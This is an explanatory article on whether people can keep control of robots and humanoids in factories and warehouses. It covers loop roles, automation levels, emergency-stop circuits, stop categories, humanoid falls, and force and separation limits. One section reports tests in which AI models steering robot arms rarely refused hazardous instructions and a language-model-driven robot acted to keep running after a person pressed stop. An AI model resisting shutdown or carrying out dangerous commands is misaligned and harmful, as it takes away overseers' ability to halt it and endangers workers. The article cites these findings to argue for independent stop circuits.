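# Whether humans can stay in control of robots and humanoids in warehouses and factories

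## What it means for a person to control an industrial robot

An industrial robot is a machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools under computer control and that its owner can reprogram for another job. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, takes its wording from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is one independent direction of movement, such as the turn of an elbow. ISO has a looser class, the service robot, for machines that do useful tasks for people or equipment, and the IFR includes warehouse transport robots in that class.

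For decades, it was fairly obvious who controlled an industrial robot. An engineer programmed each movement, a fence kept everyone else away, and the arm stopped when somebody opened the gate. Who controls a robot is less obvious now because many robots work outside fences, among people, and a growing number follow models that learned their movements from examples. Whether a person controls one of these robots depends on what that person can do while it runs.

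### The machines

The oldest type is the fenced industrial robot. It works in a workcell, an area separated from people, and repeats a programmed path, for instance to spot-weld car bodies. It can be fast and heavy because nobody should be within its reach.

A cobot, short for collaborative robot, works close to people without a full fence. Its makers rely on light materials, rounded edges and limits on speed and force, or on sensors that detect a person. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the first cobots in 1996. Those had no driving power, so the worker pushed the load and the machine only steered it. Robot safety standards do not define the word "cobot", because whether a robot is safe near people depends on its task. An arm that may be harmless when it sorts foam chips is dangerous with a blade in its gripper. The more exact term is "collaborative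 application", a robot task designed so that people and the robot can safely share a space.

Mobile warehouse robots are wheeled machines that carry shelves, bins or pallets. Software usually assigns trips and routes for the whole fleet, so a worker who meets a robot in an aisle often did not send it there.

A humanoid is a general-purpose robot with arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels. One on legs has to balance constantly, even when its network connection fails. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers handle this by separating slower tasks from faster ones. In one system, GR00T N1, one module interprets images and instructions 10 times a second and another produces movements 120 times a second. Planning can tolerate some delay, so it can run on a computer elsewhere in the building, but balance control has to run on the robot.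 A person can therefore approve a plan, but not the individual corrections that keep the robot upright.

Humanoids have also moved furthest from written programs to trained models. A written program is a list of instructions. If an arm drops a part, an engineer can find the line that opened the gripper and change it. A trained model is a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples or score well in practice runs. If a robot running a trained model drops a part, usually no single number is the cause, so engineers have to gather new examples, train the model again, and test the new version, including on tasks that already worked. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026) reports a claim by the Californian company Figure that one learned model with 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and stability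 in its humanoid. Training lets a robot cope with a part that lies slightly askew, where a fixed path would miss it, but engineers can no longer tell in advance what the robot will do by reading the program. The industry uses the term "physical AI" for AI that senses and acts through a machine. Its most common form in new humanoids is the vision-language-action model, a trained network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into movements.

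### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a robot loads sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture, a frame that clamps them in place while a second robot welds them. Figure's humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and ordinary robot arms do so in many factories.

A person is *in the loop* when the robot cannot take a given step until that person acts or approves. For example, a robot sets a part in a fixture and waits. The clamps close only after a worker checks how the part sits and presses a button.

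A person is *on the loop* when the robot acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The clamps now close without a button press. The worker watches one or more fixtures on a screen and can halt any of them.

People are *out of the loop* when none of them can intervene before a robot's step takes effect. For example, a worker might learn about a crooked part from the inspection station an hour later.

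These terms describe a person's role in a single step, not in the robot's work as a whole. The same worker can be in the loop for clearing a jam and on the loop for normal loading, but is always out of the loop for a legged robot's balance corrections. A company's statement that it keeps "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies the steps at which the robot waits for a person.

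### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan called the wider arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, while a machine carries out the continuous control. Like a supervisor directing a subordinate, the person communicates with the machine now and then, mostly about the unpredictable parts of the job, and the machine handles the well-defined parts using its own sensors. At the welding fixture, the worker enters a part number and a batch size, watches, and steps in when a part jams, while the controller moves the joints. In teleoperation, by contrast, a person directly drives the robot's movements from a distance.

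The idea grew out of work on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their arms, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. No machine at the time could do one-off jobs under water by itself, so the practical course was to add a modest amount of computer help to remotely driven machines and leave planning and decisions to the operator. Sheridan and Verplank addressed how much help to add with a scale of ten levels of automation. Most people now cite the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table applies that version to the choice of how to grip and place a part.

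| Level | What the computer does | At the welding fixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The worker chooses the grip and drives the arm |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A screen lists every possible grip |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one, and the worker carries it out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The arm loads the part after the worker presses "confirm" |
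| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The arm loads the part after a countdown unless the worker presses "hold" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The arm loads the part and the screen reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The worker can look up what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and selects what to report | The screen shows only faults above a set threshold |
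| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The cell has no display and accepts no input |

Levels 1 to 5 keep a person in the loop, and level 6 puts the person on the loop. From level 7 upwards, any report comes after the robot has acted, so the worker is still on the loop only if she can watch the arm and interrupt it. Level 6 replaces the approval button of level 5 with a countdown, so if the worker is distracted, the arm goes ahead instead of waiting for her.

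Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four kinds of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level, so a loading robot may move entirely by itself but leave every choice about doubtful parts to a worker. They warned designers that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it, since it can give the operator new things to coordinate. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) object that a single ordered scale of autonomy lacks context and disregards differences between functions. A worker who cannot see the part has less control with a level 5 button than a worker who can see it has with a level 6 countdown.

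### Four tests of real control

A worker controls a robot if they know what is happening, have time to act, have a working means of intervening, and have the authority to use it. A worker who lacks any of these is not in control, even if they are in the loop.

The tests are based mainly on work by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The researchers take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person needs four things to achieve this: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three together also make a person morally responsible for an outcome.

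A person does not need perfect knowledge of a robot to control it. The worker at the fixture has to know that the arm is holding a bent part, that the clamps are about to close, which button keeps them from closing, and what will happen to the arm and the line if she presses it. She does not have to understand the robot's neural network.

Sterz and colleagues include time within their other conditions, but it deserves its own test on a factory floor because people there often lack it even when the other conditions are met. They point out that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that a person may physically miss an option that is open for a split second. A person can still be in control when acting quickly, though. They count it as a real decision when an overseer sees a robot about to injure someone and hits the stop button by reflex.

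Options that only seem to influence the system, called pseudo-options, do not count as a working means of control. Examples include a broken stop button and an overseer's reports that nobody acts on. An expensive option does count, so a button that halts the entire production line gives the worker causal power even if she hesitates to press it.

That hesitation leads to authority, for which the better source is Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. They adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems by Flemisch and colleagues, which one can write as

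ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should be held responsible only for what they have authority over, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A plant breaks the first rule if it blames a worker for bad welds when only the shift engineer may stop the cell. It breaks the second if it gives the worker the final say over forty robots that she cannot keep track of. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues stress the second failure because it is easily mistaken for control. Their example is a manager who has the final say on hiring but just approves the software's recommendations.

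The tests are not fully independent. In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) compared overseers who had a meaningful choice with overseers who had none. Those without a choice felt less connected to the crash that followed, and they also felt less knowledgeable. This finding is about how knowledgeable people felt, not what they knew, but it suggests that a worker whose button does nothing may in time stop looking at the robot.

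Two of the four conditions in Sterz and colleagues concern the person more than the workplace. An overseer who is exhausted, or so bored that her mind wanders, lacks self-control in their sense. She may also have a conflicting interest, such as a production target. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the job motivating. A person who meets all four conditions is able to control the robot but may still not do so.

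### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers discuss much the same problem under the name "meaningful human control". The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and the demand that people keep both control of them and moral responsibility for them. Researchers have since applied it to automated cars, surgical robots and medical diagnosis.

The most influential account of meaningful human control, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. A loading arm that slows down when someone reaches into the fixture, but not when a shadow crosses it, tracks a reason that matters. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs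 or works with the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and its possible effects.

That person can be far away. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that the human will behind a system may be that of designers or legislators, with no direct human action at the moment of operation. Meaningful human control and the four tests can therefore give different results. A factory might satisfy tracing through one excellent engineer in another city while the worker next to the arm has no way to stop it. Or the worker might have a perfect stop button even though nobody ever considered whether the robot should do this job near people. The four tests concern the person who has to act during operation and do little to assess whether the robot serves the right ends.

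*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track people's immediate instructions without tracking their broader goals. A robot bought to reduce injuries might follow each instruction to load faster and still defeat that purpose. Some critics find the whole concept too vague to guide design. Partly in reply, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties to make it usable, one of which is the ability and authority requirement.

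### How many robots there are

Nearly all factory robots today are of the older kinds. The IFR counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and more than 600,000 new installations that year. Manufacturers now have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees worldwide, and 1,066 in South Korea. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, the group that includes mobile warehouse robots.

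Humanoids are few by comparison, and their exact number is unknown. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC put worldwide shipments at close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, against about 18,500 in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 for the same period. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists these figures alongside a count of 19,100 by Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives the most recent figures, also from Counterpoint, of more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

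IDC estimates that about 70% of these machines shipped in the first half, roughly 17,500 robots, went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, some 7,500, went into real-world work, which also includes shops and tourism. The real-world share is rising quickly. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that labs, stages and similar uses accounted for 83.8% a year earlier.

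Factories and warehouses get less than that 30%. Counterpoint Research assigns 13% of first-half shipments to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, or about 4,000 humanoids in total. At the 2025 rate, factories install some 300,000 industrial robots in half a year, about 75 for each of those humanoids. DIGITIMES attributes the growth after June mainly to shops, theme parks and public venues. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) is more optimistic, describing humanoids as "starting to clock in for work", but shipment figures show who received a robot, not whether it is being used for work.

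The known humanoid deployments are narrow. Sellers lists Agility Robotics' Digit, which has moved more than 100,000 bins at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, and the Figure robots at BMW, which loaded more than 90,000 parts in 11 months before Figure retired them. Each did one task in one controlled area. The totals do not show how often a person had to step in. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

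### Two expectations

The case that people can keep control starts with the fact that these robots enter a workplace one station at a time, and people choose the station. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) quotes Lou Lingtong, general manager of the garment-robot company Aitu, as saying that humanoids do individual processes well but remain "unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement". A robot with a learned model can stand behind the same fence as one with a written program, and the same stop circuit can cut its power. Industry has decades of experience running millions of robots under human supervision. Oversight can also work. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and to training that exposes people to such errors so that they recognise them later.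 Designers already treat control as part of their job. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, include among their measures of success whether people can anticipate, rely on and override a fleet of humanoids. On this view, a loss of control would result from bad design or management, which a company or legislator could correct.

The argument that control will erode starts with robots that work well. Candelon and Asséo, the latter of whom has a commercial interest in the field, write that physical AI is arriving far faster than companies or governments are preparing for. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) concedes that AI-driven autonomy makes human oversight more complex, even as it makes it more necessary. People overseeing a reliable robot have little reason to watch it, and after enough quiet shifts their inattention becomes a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness.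 Sterz and colleagues repeat an irony noted by earlier critics, that companies bring in such systems to do better than people, then appoint people to catch the systems' mistakes. One site may also come to run hundreds of robots, each with a model that nobody can read line by line, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* finds both tracking and tracing harder to satisfy for AI that acts by itself. Workers would keep the stop button and the formal right to press it, but they could still lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, because they would have less time for each robot, understand each one less well, and lose more output with each stop.

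## How a person stops a robot

Of the four things a worker needs to control a robot, engineers have the most experience with the means of intervening. On most industrial robots, this is a red emergency stop button. Pressing it starts a fixed sequence that stops the robot through its motors and brakes. The sequence is very dependable for an arm in a workcell, but less suitable for a robot that has to balance or is halfway through a risky movement.

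### From the button to the brakes

According to the German occupational safety institute IFA (2017), a safety function has three parts: a sensor, logic that processes the sensor's signal, and an actuator that acts on the machine.

The sensor at the welding fixture is the stop button. It usually contains two pairs of electrical contacts, which carry current until someone presses the button and opens both pairs. A cut cable also interrupts the current, so the robot stops and the worker isn't left with a button that doesn't work.

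The logic is a safety relay or a safety controller, a small computer separate from the one that runs the robot's program. It reads both pairs of contacts and treats any disagreement between them as a fault. It then signals the drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors, and they stop supplying the energy that could turn the motors. Engineers call this "safe torque off".

Without power, a robot arm would sag under its own weight, so its joints have brakes. An electromagnet holds each brake open against a spring, and the spring closes it when the current stops. IFA calls for extra protection, such as a second mechanical brake, on vertical axes because gravity can pull them down.

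Stop signals can also travel as messages on a robot's data network, as they do in Agility Robotics' two-legged humanoid, Digit. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) lists a protocol for such safety messages among the robot's new features, together with an emergency stop button and a safety controller. With protocols of this kind, the receiving device goes into its safe state if it doesn't get a valid message at short intervals.

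### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. The descriptions of movement below follow the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish cobot manufacturer.

| Category | Power to the motors | What the arm does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | A fault in the safety system |
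| 1 | Stays on until the arm is still, then goes off | Slows down along its programmed path | An emergency stop that needs a controlled finish |
| 2 | Stays on | Slows down, then holds its position | A short pause while someone is in the area |

A Category 0 stop is the simplest and depends on the fewest parts, but it does not always bring a machine to rest the fastest. *Definitions*, from the drive manufacturer Schneider Electric, warns users to stay out of the area until an axis has finished coasting.

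An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. It also has to override every other function in every operating mode, according to *Emergency stop considerations* by the motor manufacturer JVL. A Category 2 stop leaves the motors powered. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, notes that this allows a quicker restart and causes less wear. However, the safety system has to keep checking that the motors stay still.

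### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, while a protective stop usually starts automatically when a light curtain, laser scanner or gate switch detects a person. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both and the emergency stop to be independent.

Safety engineers rely mainly on the protective stop. In *Robot stopping functions*, a safety manual for its robots, ABB tells customers not to use the emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards. IFA likewise calls the emergency stop a complementary measure, for cases in which guards and sensors have failed or somebody has bypassed them. IFA therefore expects the button to be reliable.

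After an emergency stop, a person has to reset and restart the system, but OSHA allows some robots to resume by themselves after a protective stop, once sensors confirm that everyone has left. Automatic restarts can be dangerous if the sensor is wrong or if someone misunderstands why the robot is still, so a stopped robot is safe to work on only after someone has locked its power off. In one accident that OSHA describes, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it caused the sensor to signal the robot to resume its path, and the robot struck the worker.

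### How often the stop itself fails

Manufacturers rate a safety function by its performance level, on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level stands for a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to do its job, for example when a stop circuit can no longer cut the power. It can lead to an injury only if somebody needs the stop before anyone repairs the fault.

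A designer finds the level a function needs by asking how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. For instance, level d is appropriate if a machine could cause permanent injury and people are often near it but can usually get out of the way. If they can hardly avoid the injury, as with the falling blade of a paper-cutting guillotine, the function needs level e.

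Level d means at least 10⁻⁷ but fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The Robot Report gives this level for the functions of Digit's safety controller. The average time between dangerous failures is the inverse of the rate, so

1 / 10⁻⁶ = 1 million hours, and 1 / 10⁻⁷ = 10 million hours.

A robot running day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, would therefore have one dangerous failure of its stop function about every 114 to 1,140 years on average. On two shifts, or about 4,000 hours a year, the range is 250 to 2,500 years.

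These are averages, and no robot lasts that long. Over 20 years of continuous running, a robot has about a 2% to 16% chance of at least one such failure. A company with 1,000 robots running around the clock should expect roughly one to nine such failures a year across the fleet, so regular tests of the stop function matter even at level d.

The rating applies to the whole chain, so IFA adds up the failure rates of the button, the logic and every drive whose movement could hurt the person at that spot. It warns that too many drives can push the total over the limit. A humanoid has many more joints than an ordinary robot arm, so a given level is harder for it to reach.

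Failure rates mostly describe random hardware faults. Software errors and design mistakes do not occur at a steady rate, so manufacturers have to control them by other means. The failure-rate calculation also assumes that the designer chose the right safety function. A circuit that cuts power very reliably is a good safety function only if the machine is safe without power.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

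An arm on a fixed base is usually safe without power, but a robot on two legs usually is not, because it can fall. When its motors lose power, its legs go limp and fold unless the joints have brakes, which lock them in position. Even with its joints locked, the robot stays up only if its centre of mass is over its feet, and in the middle of a step it often is not.

The fall is quick. For small angles, a rigid body that starts from rest with a lean θ₀ leans further according to

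θ(t) ≈ θ₀ cosh(t/τ),

where τ is about 0.3 seconds for a body of human height. A lean of one degree grows to ten degrees in about 0.9 seconds. A worker who hits the button because a humanoid is too close may therefore bring it down on herself.

The most thorough treatment of the problem is *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by Prather, Keller and other members of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. The group calls stability "the critical bottleneck" for humanoid standards. It found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands by itself, and so do not cover one that has to keep correcting its balance. The average humanoid in the database the group used is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all models have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. After a catastrophic failure, such a robot would probably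 tumble or slump and trap whatever is underneath. Prather and Keller note that humanoids differ from cobots in this respect, because a humanoid can hurt a bystander it was not touching. They want tests and performance measures made for robots that balance actively. Robots with a broad wheeled base avoid much of the problem.

Agility's Digit uses a Category 1 stop. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, after someone presses the button, the motors keep their power long enough for the robot to come to rest without falling over, and then the power goes off.

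A Category 1 stop, which slows the robot before cutting the power, is clearly better than an immediate cut, but it depends on more parts. The robot's balance software has to keep working until the power is cut, and in some humanoids that software is a trained model. In one version on IFA's list, the safety system monitors the slowdown and cuts the power after the robot has come to a standstill. In another, it starts a timer and cuts the power when the time is up, whatever the robot is doing. With the timer, a failure of the balance software cannot keep the motors running. The robot may still fall, so people still need to keep a safe distance from it.

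### When stopping halfway is the danger

Falling is one example of how stopping a robot mid-movement can be dangerous. Suppose an arm is carrying a heavy casting over a bench when a worker leans in underneath. If the power goes off immediately, the brakes hold the arm, but a suction gripper may drop the casting. OSHA warns that in a hydraulic robot, a loss of pressure can drop the arm itself on a worker. If the arm instead stops with its power on, the casting stays above the worker's head until she gets out. Letting the arm move for another second to set the casting down might be safest, or the casting might hit her. The right choice depends on the gripper, the load and where she is.

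A person caught in a machine may need it to move again after it stops. In IFA's example design for a paper guillotine, springs push the clamping bar and the knife back up, because someone caught under the bar would stay caught if it only halted. Tasks in which a robot controls force, such as pushing a part into a tight hole, are another special case. The robot software company Intrinsic provides a general stop command but tells programmers to use a different one for these tasks.

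Ordinary robot programs can stop a robot in more than one way. *Stop with RAPID instructions* describes one instruction in ABB's programming language that lets the arm finish its current move before stopping, and another that interrupts the move at once. Programmers can choose between them because they know what each move is for.

In *Physical AI Safety* (November 2026), the engineer Gill-Lakhowal proposed extending this to robots that act more independently. Automation teams would define approved exit states, which are conditions in which a robot may end an action early. For the casting, the exit state might be "back on the pallet" during the first half of the movement and "on the bench" during the second.

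The proposal treats the loss of permission separately from a fault or a hazard. A robot can lose permission to do something safe, for instance if a supervisor cancels an order while the robot is holding a casting in the air. Nobody is in danger, so there is no reason to cut the power. The robot should put the casting down in an approved place and wait.

Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to look first at what they already have. Valves often have a set position for power failures, and many packaging machines follow PackML, a shared scheme of machine states such as "held", "stopped" and "aborted", set out in ISA's *Machine and Unit States* (2015). These may provide suitable exits, but a team has to check that they cover every action.

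The team then tests the robot by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved plan. The team also records how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors, who approved each exit, and what permission the robot had throughout the action.

Random timing helps because engineers otherwise tend to test at convenient moments, such as between two moves, but it takes many trials. If stopping is dangerous for only 0.2 seconds of a 20-second cycle, each trial has a 1% chance of hitting that interval, and a team needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Engineers who already suspect a dangerous moment should test it directly. Exit states suit a robot with a fixed list of actions better than one that works out new movements from a spoken instruction, because nobody can approve an exit for an unforeseen action.

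### Why the stop must not pass through the model

A robot's safety stop should not depend on its model, because the stop would then fail whenever the model failed, which is when people are most likely to need it. If the robot understands language, people can also tell it to stop and let its model work out the safest way, but only as a convenience.

The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* concludes that black-box models can carry out harmful actions without anyone detecting the error, and that robots therefore need separate checks while they run. People also cannot rely on a model to refuse a dangerous task. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports on a benchmark in which three AI models controlling real robot arms received deliberately hazardous instructions. The researchers recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from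 one model on one task. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes tests in which a language model steering a robot sometimes acted to keep running after a person had pressed stop.

Even a model that had never done any of this would be hard to certify. Engineers can calculate a relay's failure rate from long experience with relays, but they have no comparable record for a new model, so they would have to test it. Showing with 95% confidence that a constant failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or four months for 1,000 robots running continuously. Further training changes the model, so the testing would have to start again.

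A separate stop circuit avoids all this, which gives robots an advantage over purely digital AI agents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how hard it is to interrupt a software agent. Halting the model does not recall instructions it has already sent, and an agent that loses access to one tool may find another route. By contrast, every movement of a robot's joints needs power from its drives. A circuit that controls this power can stop the motors without any information about the model, the network or the instruction that started the movement.

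Limiting devices are normal practice in robotics. OSHA defines them as devices that stop all of a robot's motion independently of its programs. For AI agents generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

A camera system with a trained model might recognise that a worker is about to trip into a robot's path before a simple scanner detects anything, so there is good reason to let it request a stop. But it must not be able to delay or cancel a stop that came from a person or a safety sensor. A humanoid's balance model can also help carry out a stop, provided that a separate timer limits how long it keeps the power on.

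### A veto, if someone notices

Even an emergency stop that works perfectly lets a person halt a robot but not correct it. If a robot keeps putting parts in the wrong bin, a worker can stop it each time, but pressing the button does not change which bin it uses. The Singapore Consensus calls for operators to be able to pause, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and to redirect it without ending the whole job. An emergency stop provides only one of these four abilities. The others require an interface through which a person can change the task, and someone with the authority to use it.

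A person also has to stop the robot in time. If a worker needs one second to notice a problem and hit the emergency button, an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before it begins to slow. In another accident on OSHA's list, a worker entered the area of a robot in automatic operation and was pinned between the robot and a post. OSHA names inadequate guarding as a possible cause, since the worker could walk in without triggering a protective stop. An emergency button is little help to a worker who hasn't seen the robot coming or can't reach the button.

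Programmers working within a robot's reach hold a three-position enabling switch, which can stop the robot even if they haven't noticed a problem. The robot can move only while they keep the switch in the middle position, so it stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright. Its speed is also limited to 250 millimetres per second, instead of 2 metres per second. This keeps a person in the loop for every moment of movement, but it makes the robot slow and takes one trained person's full attention per robot. Factories accept these drawbacks for programming and repairs, but in normal production they let the robot run until a person or sensor stops it.

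## How robots and people share a floor safely

A fence protects people even when nobody is paying attention, but it takes up floor space and keeps people from working with the robot. Without a fence, something else has to keep a moving robot from hurting people who may not have noticed it. Engineers have four established methods for this, which differ mainly in whether the robot may move while a person is close and whether it may touch them.

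### Four methods

With *monitored standstill*, the person and the robot take turns in the shared area. Before anyone enters, the robot makes a Category 2 stop, which leaves its motors powered. If a joint then moves, the safety controller cuts the power. At the welding fixture, the arm would stay still while a worker wiped the clamps and resume after she had stepped back.

With *hand guiding*, the worker holds a handle near the gripper, keeps an enabling switch pressed, and pushes the robot, which follows at a limited speed. This suits heavy parts that need careful placing. For example, the robot can carry the weight of a dashboard while the worker steers it into the car.

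*Speed and separation monitoring* lets a robot work by itself near people as long as it can always stop before it reaches anyone. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) says factories usually do this with either a light curtain, which works like an electronic fence, or scanners that monitor two zones around the robot. With scanners, the robot slows down when someone enters the outer zone and stops when someone enters the inner one.

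*Power and force limiting* is the only method that allows a robot moving by itself to touch someone. Designers give the arm a cobot's light build, pad it, and close gaps that could trap a finger. The robot also measures the load on its joints and stops when it meets resistance.

A workplace can combine these methods. Svarny and colleagues did so with a KUKA arm, a depth camera and software that located the parts of a person's body. An operator regularly reached into the robot's space to swap an object. The arm got the most work done when it ran at up to 1 metre per second until the operator came within a set distance, then slowed to 0.42 metres per second, a speed at which contact was acceptable. It stopped only if the operator's head came close. The tracking software was not safety-rated, so a factory could not have relied on it to protect anyone.

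### How hard a robot may hit someone

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition listed all four methods but gave no details of how to carry them out, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) points out. An engineer who wanted to let a robot touch people had no agreed limit on how hard the contact could be.

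ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body and distinguished two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something, so the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil. People can tolerate more force in a brief blow than in a clamp, so the limits differ.

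Engineers then turn a force limit into a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes this as a cap on the kinetic energy that a collision may transfer. The calculation treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing the spring until it pushes back with the maximum force F takes an energy of F²/2k. A collision at speed v delivers at most ½μv², where μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part:

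1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body.

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed,

v = F / √(kμ).

Suppose, for illustration, that a person's torso has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and that the limit on contact force is 200 newtons. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg could then move at up to 0.45 metres per second, while a humanoid with an effective mass of 130 kg could move at only 0.23 metres per second. Force limiting therefore works best for small, light robots, and it makes them slow. It also doesn't protect people from a falling humanoid, because limiting the speed of its arms doesn't reduce the energy of its whole body as it falls.

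### Why the standard no longer mentions collaborative robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated the 2016 specification, so guidance that engineers had treated as a recommendation is now required of anyone who claims to meet the standard. It gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It also requires engineers to measure the forces and pressures of contact, because calculation alone is no longer enough.

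The 2011 edition described collaboration as a state in which purpose-designed robots work with a person. The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and defines a "collaborative application" instead. Hartmann and colleagues explain that this is because safety depends on a risk assessment of the whole application, not just the robot.

The change of wording also makes it clearer that the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working installation, has to assess each application. A factory cannot make collaboration safe just by buying a particular robot. A new tool or a different part can invalidate an earlier assessment.

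Speed limits and safety zones used to depend largely on physical stops and fences, but in many installations they are now settings in a safety controller. Anyone who can change those settings can make a safe application dangerous without touching the robot. The 2025 edition therefore adds requirements to protect against unauthorised changes and to assess cyber threats.

### How far away a robot has to stay

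In speed and separation monitoring, the robot needs enough distance to stop before it and the person meet. Both may be moving, and the person may keep walking after the robot has begun to brake. The minimum distance has four parts: how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot travels while it reacts, how far it travels while it stops, and allowances for error. With uniform braking, as in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), the formula is

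S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + ½·v_r·T_s + C.

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. C stands for the allowances for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for the distance a hand can reach past a sensor before it is detected.

The usual value for the person's speed is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) takes it from another standard, ISO 13855. The table gives the distance for two robots, using illustrative values. Both move at 1 metre per second, react in 0.1 seconds and need allowances of 0.3 metres. The first brakes in 0.4 seconds, while the second is a legged robot that needs 1.5 seconds to settle into a stable position.

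| Part of the distance | Stops in 0.4 s | Settles in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks during reaction and stopping | 0.80 m | 2.56 m |
| Robot travels during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot travels while stopping | 0.20 m | 0.75 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.40 m | 3.71 m |

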